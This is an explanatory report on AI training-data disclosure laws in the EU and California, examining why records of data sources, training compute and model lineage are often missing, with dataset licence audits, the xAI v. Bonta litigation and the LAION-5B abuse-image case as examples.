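# AI disclosure laws and missing records of training data, computing power and model ancestry

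## What a disclosure duty takes for granted

AI disclosure laws require companies to state where a model's training data came from, how much computing power the training took, and which earlier models it builds on. The European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013 both require developers to publish a summary of their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares such rules to nutrition labels on food. But a laboratory can measure the sugar in a biscuit, whereas most of what the AI laws ask about is a model's history, and very little of that history can be recovered from the finished model. Companies can disclose the rest only if someone recorded it.

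Tern is a fictional small software company that sells a program that drafts letters for housing associations. It downloaded the program's language model from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, and trained it further on 40,000 letters from its customers' files. The model's maker had trained it on several collections of text, including a public dataset that a university group had compiled from web pages. Tern must now state where its data and model came from.

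Tern can easily describe the letters because it has the files and the contracts. For everything else, it depends on other people's records. The model's page on Hugging Face names the web dataset but describes the other collections only as "curated text". The university group published a list of web addresses without authors' names, and many of the pages have since changed. Nobody recorded whether a chatbot wrote any of them. Tern can write to the model's maker but may get no reply.

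A law that requires Tern to answer these questions assumes that someone recorded each fact, that the record survived, and that Tern can obtain it. Lawmakers have some reason to assume this. Shen and colleagues think developers probably know or control parts of the data supply chain when they work with the people who produce the data. That is a fair assumption for a developer that contracts with a vendor for labelled conversations, but a much weaker one for Tern, which never dealt with anyone who collected the web pages.

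Many real companies are in a position like Tern's. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025 and found a growing layer of organisations that adapt, compress and repackage other people's models. These organisations have less information to work with than they used to, because the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. These figures are shares of downloads, so they reflect the models people use, not what the average uploader discloses.

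In EU law, a *provider* is a company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. The term in California law is *developer*. Tern is a *downstream modifier*, a company that changes a model someone else made. Everyone whose work goes into a model before the disclosing company's own is *upstream*: the people who wrote the text, the compilers of datasets, data vendors, suppliers of chips and cloud computing, and the makers of earlier models.

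### How a model is made and who holds the records

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights in many small steps until the model predicts its training examples well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the work into stages. Different developers sometimes carry out different stages, so the records end up in different places.

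Developers and hired data workers first gather text, images or audio, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and convert the rest into a standard format. *Data provenance* is the record of where the data came from, who made it, what rights cover it and who has handled it. Shen and colleagues separate facts about a dataset, such as its size and the kinds of source in it, from facts about its supply chain: who collected the data and from whom, with what consent and under what licence. Someone who has the dataset can count its texts but cannot tell from reading them whether the writers agreed to their use.

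Provenance is easiest to lose at this early stage. Websites and data suppliers change their contents without notice, and *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains that these changes enter the dataset undetected unless the collecting software records the state of the source when it copies the data. Files also lose the labels that name their creators and rights holders. According to a UK report quoted in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), passing those labels on depends on platforms and intermediaries that the eventual developer does not control.

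The developer then pre-trains the model by feeding it billions or trillions of examples to give it broad knowledge. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (*FLOP*). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The total is the number of chips, times the seconds they ran, times the operations each chip actually performed per second. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 30 days, they carry out about 10²⁵ FLOP.

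A developer that owns its chips has all the inputs to that calculation, provided it kept its logs. If a developer rents chips, their owner also has usage records, but only the developer knows which rented hours went into the final model and which went into failed attempts.

After pre-training, developers refine the base model. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples, as Tern did with its letters. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own machines can count the operations for its own step, but usually not for anyone else's. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which the upstream company supplies the model and the computing power and the downstream company brings its data and its knowledge of the field, so each has a piece of the record that the other lacks.

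A growing share of training examples comes from AI models. *Synthetic data* is training data that an AI model generated. *Distillation* is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. When a student is trained on text its teacher wrote, the text is synthetic data and the training is distillation. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the written-out reasoning of its R1 model to fine-tune another of its models, V3. DeepSeek ran both models, so it could document the link between them. A developer that trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's model may prefer not to document the link.

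*Model lineage* is the record of the earlier models and datasets from which a model was derived. A model can have dozens of parents and can even be its own ancestor. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found that Meta had trained a version of its Llama 3.1 model in rounds on text the model itself had produced. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that "upstream" and "downstream" no longer have a clear meaning in such a loop. A form with one line for "parent model" cannot record this kind of lineage.

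### How information goes missing

Often nobody recorded the fact to be disclosed. A program that copies web pages saves the text and perhaps the address and date, but it cannot reliably identify who or what wrote the text. Hong and colleagues describe how staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, noticed an early version of Claude 4 repeating falsehoods that originated with Claude 3. The staff worked out that they had unknowingly collected Claude 3's output from the web and trained the new model on it. Despite years of practice in data handling, they discovered this only because the copied text contained errors distinctive enough to recognise. They might never have noticed accurate, unremarkable text from the same source.

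Other records exist for a while and then disappear. OpenAI trained its GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models partly on two collections called Books1 and Books2, which included books from the pirate library LibGen. Authors later sued. OpenAI (2025) told the court in a letter that it had deleted both collections in July 2022, a year before any such lawsuit. At first the company could not locate copies, but it later recovered both collections and gave them to the authors' lawyers. It never found one employee's original download, and suggested that nobody had kept it or that it was lost in a move to new servers. The reasons for the deletion are in dispute. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that a judge ordered the company to hand over its lawyers' messages about the deletion, since they might show wilful infringement. In a passage that ArcaMax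 quotes, the same judge noted that, by OpenAI's account, it has never deleted any other training datasets. The case is therefore weak evidence that developers routinely delete data, though it does suggest that data a developer cannot find may still turn up later.

A record may also exist but be held by a third party that will not share it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of 39 forms that AI vendors filled in for American local governments, 22 forms earned the lowest possible score on training data. Some of those vendors had built their products on GPT-4 or another company's model, and in interviews they described what the study calls an "inability—not unwillingness" to answer. The form was written for someone who could see the whole system. EU law only partly closes this gap. Under the AI Act, companies that build on a general-purpose model receive only part of the documentation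 meant for regulators, according to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). A regulator can therefore obtain details that these companies cannot, even when their own customers ask for them.

Sometimes each party has part of the information, but no one can combine the parts. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion images with captions. The group recommended that developers withdraw models trained on it where feasible. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, was known to be one of those models, but Cesarano and Monperrus report that nobody could list all the others, because nothing connected the dataset to the models that people had built from it. Each developer could have answered for its own model, but nobody knew which developers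 to ask.

Scattered records can be pieced together with patient work if the parties have published them. Hong and colleagues traced the ancestry of 15 model families by hand through 1,161 datasets, models and other components, in places going back nine steps. Yet in 14 of the 15 families they reached ancestors that no publication named, including in models whose makers call them fully open.

Finally, there are facts that no one can establish from the finished model. Suppose a developer has lost its training records and an auditor wants to confirm which data and procedure produced the weights. Repeating the training and comparing the results would not settle the question, because computers round numbers. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1000 if the machine adds from left to right, and to 1010 if it adds the two fours first. Chips working in parallel do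 not always add in the same order, and the tiny differences compound over millions of training steps. Two honest runs of the same procedure therefore produce different weights, so a mismatch does not prove that the data or procedure was different. A digital fingerprint of the file can confirm that the file is unaltered, but not how the developer made it. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that training provenance "cannot be reconstructed after the fact". A record kept during training would have given the auditor much of the missing information, although the auditor would then have to trust whoever kept it.

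In some of these cases, no one holds the information, because nobody recorded it, the last copy is gone, or the logs needed to establish it are lost. The information is still held when a supplier refuses to share it or when its parts are scattered among different owners.

A company that has the information but keeps it secret is in a different position. One vendor in *Disclosure or Marketing?* said it would leave its methods off the form because "that's our edge." A regulator can order such a company to disclose, offer to receive the material in confidence, or fine it for refusing. If a regulator ordered Tern to disclose who wrote the web pages it never collected, Tern could only admit that it didn't know or make up an answer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes between knowledge of risks that a supplier withholds for commercial reasons and risks that the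 supplier doesn't know about.

Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer never recorded a figure or chose not to disclose it. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) found that fewer than 0.2% of more than 2.1 million model repositories on Hugging Face state the carbon emissions or energy use of training. Some of the remaining uploaders never measured their electricity use, and others may know the figure but have left the field empty.

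## What AI laws require developers to disclose

California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), known as AB 2013, has no provision for a developer that does not know what data was used to develop its system. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 1 January 2022. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in California, free or for payment, must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it. The only exemptions are for systems used solely to ensure security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

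The law's definition of a developer includes a company that substantially modifies someone else's system. Fine-tuning counts if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs. Tern would therefore be a developer if it had customers in California. The law has no size threshold and no general exemption for openly published models, according to Popular AI's newsletter article *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

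### California's twelve items

The summary must cover at least twelve items, which differ in how much they require a developer to know about other people's work.

| What the developer must state | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Own files for the immediate source; upstream for the original owners |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | Own files |
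| Number of data points | Own files |
| Types of data points | Own files |
| Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain | Upstream |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Own contracts |
| Whether they include personal information | Inspection of the data |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information | Inspection of the data, sometimes upstream |
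| Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data | Own files |
| The period of collection | Own logs for data it collected; upstream for the rest |
| The dates of first use in development | Own files |
| Whether development used synthetic data generation | Own files; upstream if a vendor did the work |

A developer with good internal records can answer half of these items without asking anyone. The copyright item looks like the hardest of the rest, but it is difficult only for a developer that wants to state that a dataset is entirely in the public domain, because it would have to check every text. Copyright protects most modern writing automatically, so a developer that trained on web pages can safely state that its data includes protected material without identifying a single author. Many developers can therefore truthfully answer "yes" without revealing whether they used a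 particular writer's work.

Collection dates are harder to supply. A developer that copied web pages itself can look up the months in its logs, but one that acquired the dataset depends on what the compiler recorded. If the compiler didn't record a date, inspecting the data won't recover it. The first item is easier because a developer may name the source of a dataset instead of its owners. For example, it could name the university group that compiled a collection of web pages and leave out the people who wrote them.

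California's wording on synthetic data also fails to cover one of the worst gaps in the records. Developers must say whether they used synthetic data generation, which the law defines as a process that creates artificial data from seed data. A developer that had only collected chatbot text from the web by accident, as Anthropic did with Claude 3's output, could plausibly answer "no".

The law is unclear about whether a company like Tern must document the data used to train the original model as well as its own. The opening words require documentation of data "used by the developer" to train the system, which would cover only Tern's 40,000 letters. But the first item on the list of required disclosures is a summary of the datasets used in the system's development, which could include everything the original model's maker used. Tern can comply fully under the narrower reading but not the broader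 one, because the model's maker describes most of its data only as "curated text".

A *knowledge standard* is the legal test of how much a company must know or find out before it may answer "unknown". AB 2013 does not set one. It has no "if known" or "best efforts" wording and no duty of reasonable inquiry. It allows for uncertainty only in the number of data points, which a developer may give as a range, or as an estimate for datasets that keep changing. Read literally, the law puts a developer that has lost a record in breach for as long as it offers the system, because the developer cannot supply the missing information.

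This affects older systems most. OpenAI deleted its two collections of books more than two years before California's governor signed the law, though it later recovered copies. A developer that had deleted its last copy would still have to describe the contents if it released the resulting system in or after January 2022.

The law weakens its disclosure requirement by asking only for a "high-level summary" without specifying how detailed it must be. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that the state's Attorney General had issued no guidance by January 2026. A developer with incomplete records can therefore cover the gap with a general phrase such as "publicly available text". A developer that has complete records but wants to keep them secret can use the same phrase, and readers cannot tell from the summaries which developer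 has the records. A knowledge standard would have required the first developer to admit the gap.

### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, issued on 24 July 2025. Providers of free and open-source models must fill it in too.

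The form has three parts. In the first, the provider identifies itself and the model, names any general-purpose model it modified to make that model, and gives the rough size of the training data. For text, the provider ticks one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle box spans a factor of 10,000, so a provider that knows its total only roughly can usually tick the right one. The public form does not include training compute, which providers estimate under separate rules and document for regulators.

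The second part lists the sources of data, and the Commission requires different detail for each kind. A provider must name and link to every "large" public dataset. A dataset is large if, after filtering, it exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same type (text, images, audio or video) that the provider used. For example, a provider that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text must name each dataset that contributed more than 300 billion. A provider that used 40 public text datasets equally, at 2.5% each, could describe them in general terms without naming any. The Commission does not allow a provider to split a dataset into pieces to avoid naming it.

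If the provider copied web pages itself, or paid someone to do it, it must name the crawlers (the copying programs), give the months of collection and list the top 10% of internet domains, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large provider that scraped a million domains would list 100,000, but if it had taken the same pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, it would report a public dataset and would not have to list any domains. A website may therefore appear in one provider's summary but not in another's, even though both trained on its pages. The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that is missing from the list, but this is voluntary.

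The Commission deliberately lets providers disclose less about private datasets, to protect trade secrets. A provider with commercial licences from rights holders has to state only that such licences exist and what types of content they cover. It has to name datasets from other private sources, such as data brokers, only if they are already publicly known, and can describe the rest in general terms. The provider knows whom it paid, so if a private dataset is unnamed, the provider has usually withheld the name rather than failed to record it.

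Providers must also state whether they trained on their users' data. They must name any other general-purpose AI model on the market that they or their contractors used to generate training data. The form's third part, on data processing, covers how providers removed illegal content and how they respected rights holders' decisions to opt out of having their work mined.

### How the EU form treats missing information

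The Commission's notice acknowledges that there is "typically limited information available" about the data behind general-purpose models. The Commission's main response was to omit the hardest questions from the form. Providers do not have to identify authors or state the copyright status of individual works. They also do not have to estimate how much chatbot text their crawlers collected by accident, because the section on synthetic data covers only data they made or commissioned.

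A company in Tern's position also has less to disclose than California may require. A downstream modifier must publish a summary only if its changes are extensive enough to make it a provider, which depends mainly on how much compute it used. The summary describes only the data the modifier added and names the model it started from, with a link to that model's own summary "where available". Tern could do all of this from its files. But the original model's summary may not be available, in which case the public still learns nothing about that model's training data.

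For a few items, the Commission lets a provider say that it does not have the information. When no link to a large public dataset exists, the provider describes the dataset and gives the approximate dates of collection, or writes "not known". If it generated training data with a model that is not on the market, it describes that model's training data "if known". It reports the regional or demographic make-up of the data only where the information is "readily available". In general, the notice requires good faith, accuracy and comprehensiveness, but it allows providers to limit some answers to information that is practicable to obtain.

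Providers of older models have a broader excuse for leaving information out. Those whose models reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary. If they cannot supply something "despite their best efforts", because the information is unavailable or retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden, they must state what is missing and justify the omission. An entry that does this is a *stated gap*.

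The clause does set a knowledge standard, though a loose one. The notice defines neither "best efforts" nor "disproportionate burden". It also lets a provider declare a gap when the information still exists but would be too burdensome to retrieve, so readers will need the justification to tell whether the information is gone or just hard to retrieve.

There is no such general excuse for newer models. The European Commission's published answers to common questions likewise offer the clause only for models from before August 2025. A good argument for this limit is that the AI Act became law in August 2024, and a company that knows it will have to answer a question can keep the record. Saving the domain of each scraped page takes almost no extra work when a crawler copies the page. A provider can also require vendors by contract to name any AI model they use.

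That argument works for data collected after the form appeared, but less well for a new model trained on old data. The Commission published the form nine days before the duty began, and a provider releasing a model that September had probably gathered and filtered its text months earlier. If it had discarded the web addresses while filtering, it could not rank the domains. The same problem can arise years later, since developers reuse old collections. The form's exceptions do not help here, because a provider may write "not known" for the collection dates of a public dataset but not for those of its own crawl.

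Even a careful provider may lack the information from suppliers and contractors needed to answer two other questions. The form asks which opt-outs the suppliers of acquired datasets respected. It also requires the name of the model that generated any synthetic data the provider commissioned, but a contractor's staff might use a chatbot without telling anyone.

The Commission excuses missing information based on a model's release date, but whether records are missing depends on when the data was collected and who collected it. Providers can realistically be expected to give full answers about data they have gathered themselves since mid-2025, but sometimes not about older or acquired data. A provider that lacks records can still disclose the gap in the form's optional comment boxes, where the Commission directs providers of older models to disclose theirs. The notice doesn't guarantee that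 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, will accept this as compliance, but inventing an answer would breach the duty of accuracy.

### High-risk systems and frontier safety laws

The AI Act also requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers, to document more than the public summary covers. Their files, which regulators can inspect, must state where the training data came from and how the provider obtained it. These duties will often apply to companies that built on another firm's general-purpose model and have seen only part of its documentation.

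The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the AI Act to delay its high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association of leasing companies. The amendment kept the duty to publish a training summary, since, according to the information page *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it rolled back nothing already in force.

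Disclosure is much easier when a company reports on its own conduct, as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require. Both laws apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer produces this information itself, by writing a policy, running a test or investigating an accident, so it rarely needs to ask a supplier. It may still have reasons to keep the results secret, and SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, as Sokhansanj points out. AB 2013 has no such provision, and the main lawsuit against it centres on that omission.

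### X.AI v. Bonta

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

One of xAI's three constitutional claims was under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. xAI argued that its choice of datasets is a trade secret that publication would destroy. Courts consider whether the owner could reasonably have expected, when it developed the information, to keep it secret. Sokhansanj therefore thinks the claim is stronger for models that predate the law, although it fails if California would accept a summary too general to reveal the secret. OpenAI and Anthropic had already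 posted summaries without suing.

The second claim was that the law compels speech, which the First Amendment restricts. How strictly a court examines such a law depends on the kind of speech. In *Zauderer* (1985), the US Supreme Court gave governments considerable freedom to make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. xAI wants to limit that freedom to narrower cases, such as preventing deceptive advertising. A similar free-speech challenge to the US rule on conflict minerals had partly succeeded.

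The third claim was that the law is too vague to follow. Of the three, this is the most relevant to missing records, because a developer with incomplete files also needs to know how general an answer may be. But xAI's case is about information it has and wants to protect, so the courts have little reason to decide what a developer should do about facts it cannot find.

In March 2026, federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry did not show it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Bernal accepted that training data could in principle be a trade secret, but held that xAI had not shown its datasets or methods to be unusually sensitive compared with its competitors', according to Tech Newsday's *Judge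 rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*. On free speech, he treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which is stricter than the *Zauderer* standard but easier for the state to satisfy than the strict scrutiny xAI had asked for.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argued that the only interest California had put forward was "consumer curiosity", which could not justify compelled speech, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). Bonta replied that the summaries help consumers choose between models, which makes them "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports.

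The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit supporting the state, compares the duty to an ingredient label. Courts have long accepted such labels, so the comparison is useful for the free-speech question. It is less useful for judging whether developers can comply, because a developer may have bought or downloaded a dataset whose contents nobody fully catalogued.

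The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The district court has paused its proceedings, and developers must comply with the law in the meantime. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so the constitutional claims will remain unresolved whichever side wins.

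A ruling by the same court on another Californian law may indicate how it would treat AB 2013. On 9 November it allowed the state to require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked a requirement to report indirect emissions, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Indirect emissions are largely those of suppliers and customers, so the requirement the court allowed covers facts that a company can mostly establish for itself. AB 2013's list includes both facts of this kind and facts that developers would need from others. However, the climate decision did not address AI, and a court could uphold or reject the whole list on other grounds.

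### Penalties and enforcement

AB 2013 has no penalty clause, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices that allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has asked for money from the fund attached to the Unfair Competition Law to monitor compliance. By January 2026 the Attorney General had brought no enforcement action. *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (Weld, 2026) reports that in March xAI was still complaining that the state had not properly told the court whether it planned to bring one. Developers therefore have no decided case on whether "unknown" is an acceptable entry.

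The EU's penalties are much larger. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum is therefore 15% of turnover. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission may check whether a provider has filled in the training data summary form correctly and order corrections, but it will not check work by work what the provider trained on. A false statement about a single book or website could therefore escape notice far more easily than a missing summary.

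The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received them, and one group of requests covered copyright and transparency and was aimed especially at companies that had published no training summary, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. A request is not a finding that the provider broke the law, but the provider must explain missing information to an authority that can fine it for a misleading reply.

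## Training data whose origin was never recorded

The university group that compiled the web dataset used to train Tern's model published web addresses but not authors' names, most likely because its software never collected them. Suppose, for example, that in 2019 a freelance journalist wrote an article about damp in rented flats for a local newspaper. The newspaper bought the right to publish it on its website, and the journalist kept the copyright. The page shows her name, the date and a copyright notice. A month later, a property-advice site copied the text without her name.

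### From a web page to a training set

A crawler visits both sites and saves each page's code with the address, the time of the visit and usually a *hash*, a digital fingerprint of the file. The journalist's name is still there at this stage, but only as words in the code, because the crawler has no field for an author or a licence. Her agreement with the newspaper was never on the page. Many sites also publish a file listing the pages that crawlers should not visit. A crawler can save that file too, but it records the wishes of whoever runs the site, which may differ from the journalist's.

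The compiler of a dataset runs a program that extracts the main text of each web page and removes the menus and adverts around it. Copyright notices usually sit at the foot of a page and authors' names on a separate line near the headline, so the program can easily remove them too. The compiler is left with plain text, a web address and a date.

Next, the compiler removes duplicates, since repeated text wastes computing power and makes a model more likely to memorise it. Exact copies have the same hash. To find near-copies, compilers commonly compare short runs of words. An article of 600 words contains 596 five-word runs. If the advice site changed one word in the middle, five of those runs would change, and the two versions would share 591 of the 601 distinct runs found in either, or 98%. A program set to merge texts that overlap by more than 80% would keep only one of them.

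This procedure does not favour the newspaper's copy. The extraction program has already removed the journalist's name and the notice that made that copy better documented, and the next program may keep whichever copy it reads first. If it keeps the advice site's copy, the dataset gives an address where the journalist's name never appeared. A provider that ranked its domains for the EU's form would then attribute her article to the advice site. The compiler could prevent this by saving the addresses of the copies it deletes, which take up far less space than the texts.

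Filters then remove pages in the wrong language, spam, pornography and text that looks badly written. The surviving pages generally keep their addresses and dates, but the compiler may not record the rejected pages or the settings used. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that changing how the software retries failed downloads can alter a dataset's contents even when the sources stay the same.

The university group now publishes its dataset, perhaps under ODC-By, an open licence for collections of data. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a large collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, explains that ODC-By does not cover the individual documents in a collection, whose authors keep their copyright. Copyright therefore protects the journalist's article as much as before, even though the dataset's page displays an open licence.

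Finally, the maker of Tern's model mixes the dataset with several others. Training software needs only the text, so a developer can drop the addresses and dates at this point without affecting the model. If the developer also deletes the original download, it can no longer tell which article came from which collection.

### Why an address does not identify a rights holder

A developer that keeps every web address still doesn't know who owns the texts. The address leads to whoever runs the website, and in the example neither operator owns the article. One page may also contain the work of several people, such as a reporter, a photographer and readers who left comments. *The Common Pile v0.1* warns that even a public-domain document may quote a book that is still in copyright.

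Web addresses also go out of date as pages change, and earlier versions may become inaccessible, as Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of research on the origins of language models' data. Owners can also change the licence. An address is therefore much more useful with the date the page was copied, because a web archive may have saved the page at about that time.

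When a developer trains a model on a news article without recording its origin, the journalist does not know that her article was used, and the developer does not know who wrote it. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* examined forty laws, court decisions and policy documents and found none that gives developers a general duty to credit the people whose work they train on. Unless a rights holder sues, neither side has much occasion to tell the other what it knows.

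Photographs can lose their labels before a crawler collects them. A camera or editing program can store the photographer's name and terms of use inside the image file, but when someone uploads the photograph, the platform often makes smaller copies that lack those fields. A crawler that collects one of these copies can't recover the name from the picture. The UK government's copyright report acknowledges that developers depend on platforms to pass labels on. A developer that respects every label it finds will therefore still use some photographs that their owners had labelled correctly.

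### What audits of datasets found

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and legal experts, has measured how much of this information popular datasets retain. Its audits concentrate on licences, which are easier to check than authorship. The first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), covered 44 widely used collections for fine-tuning language models, containing 1,858 datasets. The researchers recorded the licence that Hugging Face and two other sites listed for each dataset, then searched papers and code repositories for the licence its creators had chosen.

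Hugging Face, where a user would first look, listed no licence for 1,289 of the datasets, or 69%. The annotators found licences elsewhere for 894 of these, more than two thirds. They found no licence anywhere for 31% of all the datasets.

Hugging Face's licence entry was too permissive for 27% of the datasets, although this figure includes datasets with no label whose creators had barred commercial use. Mahari and colleagues think uploaders often confused the licence for a project's code with the licence for its data. The results are now three years old, and dataset creators were already adding licences more often. Of the datasets released in 2023, 12% had no licence, compared with roughly 50% to 80% in the years before 2022.

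A licence is worth little if the person who granted it had no right to do so. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), the Initiative's later audit of 3,916 datasets, therefore compares each dataset's licence with the terms of its original sources. The auditors had to trace some datasets back through a chain of repositories, websites and papers. Only 25% of the text datasets had licences that barred commercial use, but 99.8% of the text by volume carried such a restriction from at least one source. By volume, the share was 78% for speech and 99% for video.

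The figure for text is weak evidence about web crawls, because the audit covered text datasets for refining models after pre-training. Much of that text was generated by models, including OpenAI's, whose terms forbid using their outputs to build competing models. The auditors counted this as a restriction on commercial use, but lawyers dispute whether such terms bind someone who only downloads a dataset that another person generated.

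Researchers at Queen's University in Canada have since tracked licences from datasets to models and from models to applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examines datasets labelled with permissive licences, which allow almost any use provided that the licence text and copyright notice stay with the work. It reports that 96.5% of these datasets lacked the full licence text. Of the models trained on datasets that did include the text and a notice naming the rights holder, only 27.59% kept the notice.

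*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), the group's most recent audit, traced 232,270 chains that each ran from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Readers often cannot see this gap from the model's page, because 88.8% of the chains that began with an unlicensed dataset led to a model with a definite licence. For example, the page for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a model for comparing sentences that 1,656 applications use, displays the permissive Apache licence, but nine of the model's 21 declared training datasets have no licence.

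A specific licence label can also be false. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from the pirate library Bibliotik, circulated under the permissive MIT licence, although the books' rights holders had granted no such rights. Developers who relied on the label would have reported incorrect terms in good faith.

Jewitt and colleagues may overstate the number of missing licences in their 2026 audit of chains, because they counted the label "other" as missing and some uploaders choose it for a real but unusual licence. They also counted a popular dataset once for every chain it appears in. More importantly, they could trace only the 7.1% of models on Hugging Face whose makers declare their training data there. Nobody knows whether the makers of the other models handle licences better or worse.

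### Could anyone list the models trained on LAION-5B?

Auditors start with a dataset or a model and trace it back to its sources. When researchers found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B in December 2023, they needed to trace forward from the dataset to every model trained on it.

The dataset's design made this difficult. David Thiel, who led the investigation at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Hendrix (2023) in the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that LAION-5B is a list of image addresses and does not contain the images themselves. The list also gives captions, dimensions and a few automatic estimates, such as whether an image has a watermark. Each developer downloads the images from the original websites, so LAION, the nonprofit that compiled the list, could withdraw it but could not remove the copies developers had already downloaded. Stanford Internet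 Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* also describes open datasets as hard to clean because no central authority hosts the data.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes a search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in a LAION dataset. Thiel began with the images that LAION's own software had scored as most likely to be unsafe. He sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known abuse images, and a Canadian child-protection charity checked the matches. He then searched the dataset for similar images and also used hashes to find exact copies. About 30% of the addresses he checked no longer worked. Developers who had downloaded those images earlier might have trained on them, but an investigator with only the dead addresses could not see what the images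 had shown.

Old image hashes made the dataset much easier to clean. LAION had computed them in early 2023 to stop attackers from substituting other pictures at the listed addresses. Because it had these hashes, it could later check its list without opening any images. It compared the list with 16.2 million hashes from child-protection organisations and others from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead (LAION, 2024). Nobody had planned to use the hashes to remove illegal material, which is a good argument for keeping records that take little effort to make, even before anyone has a use for them.

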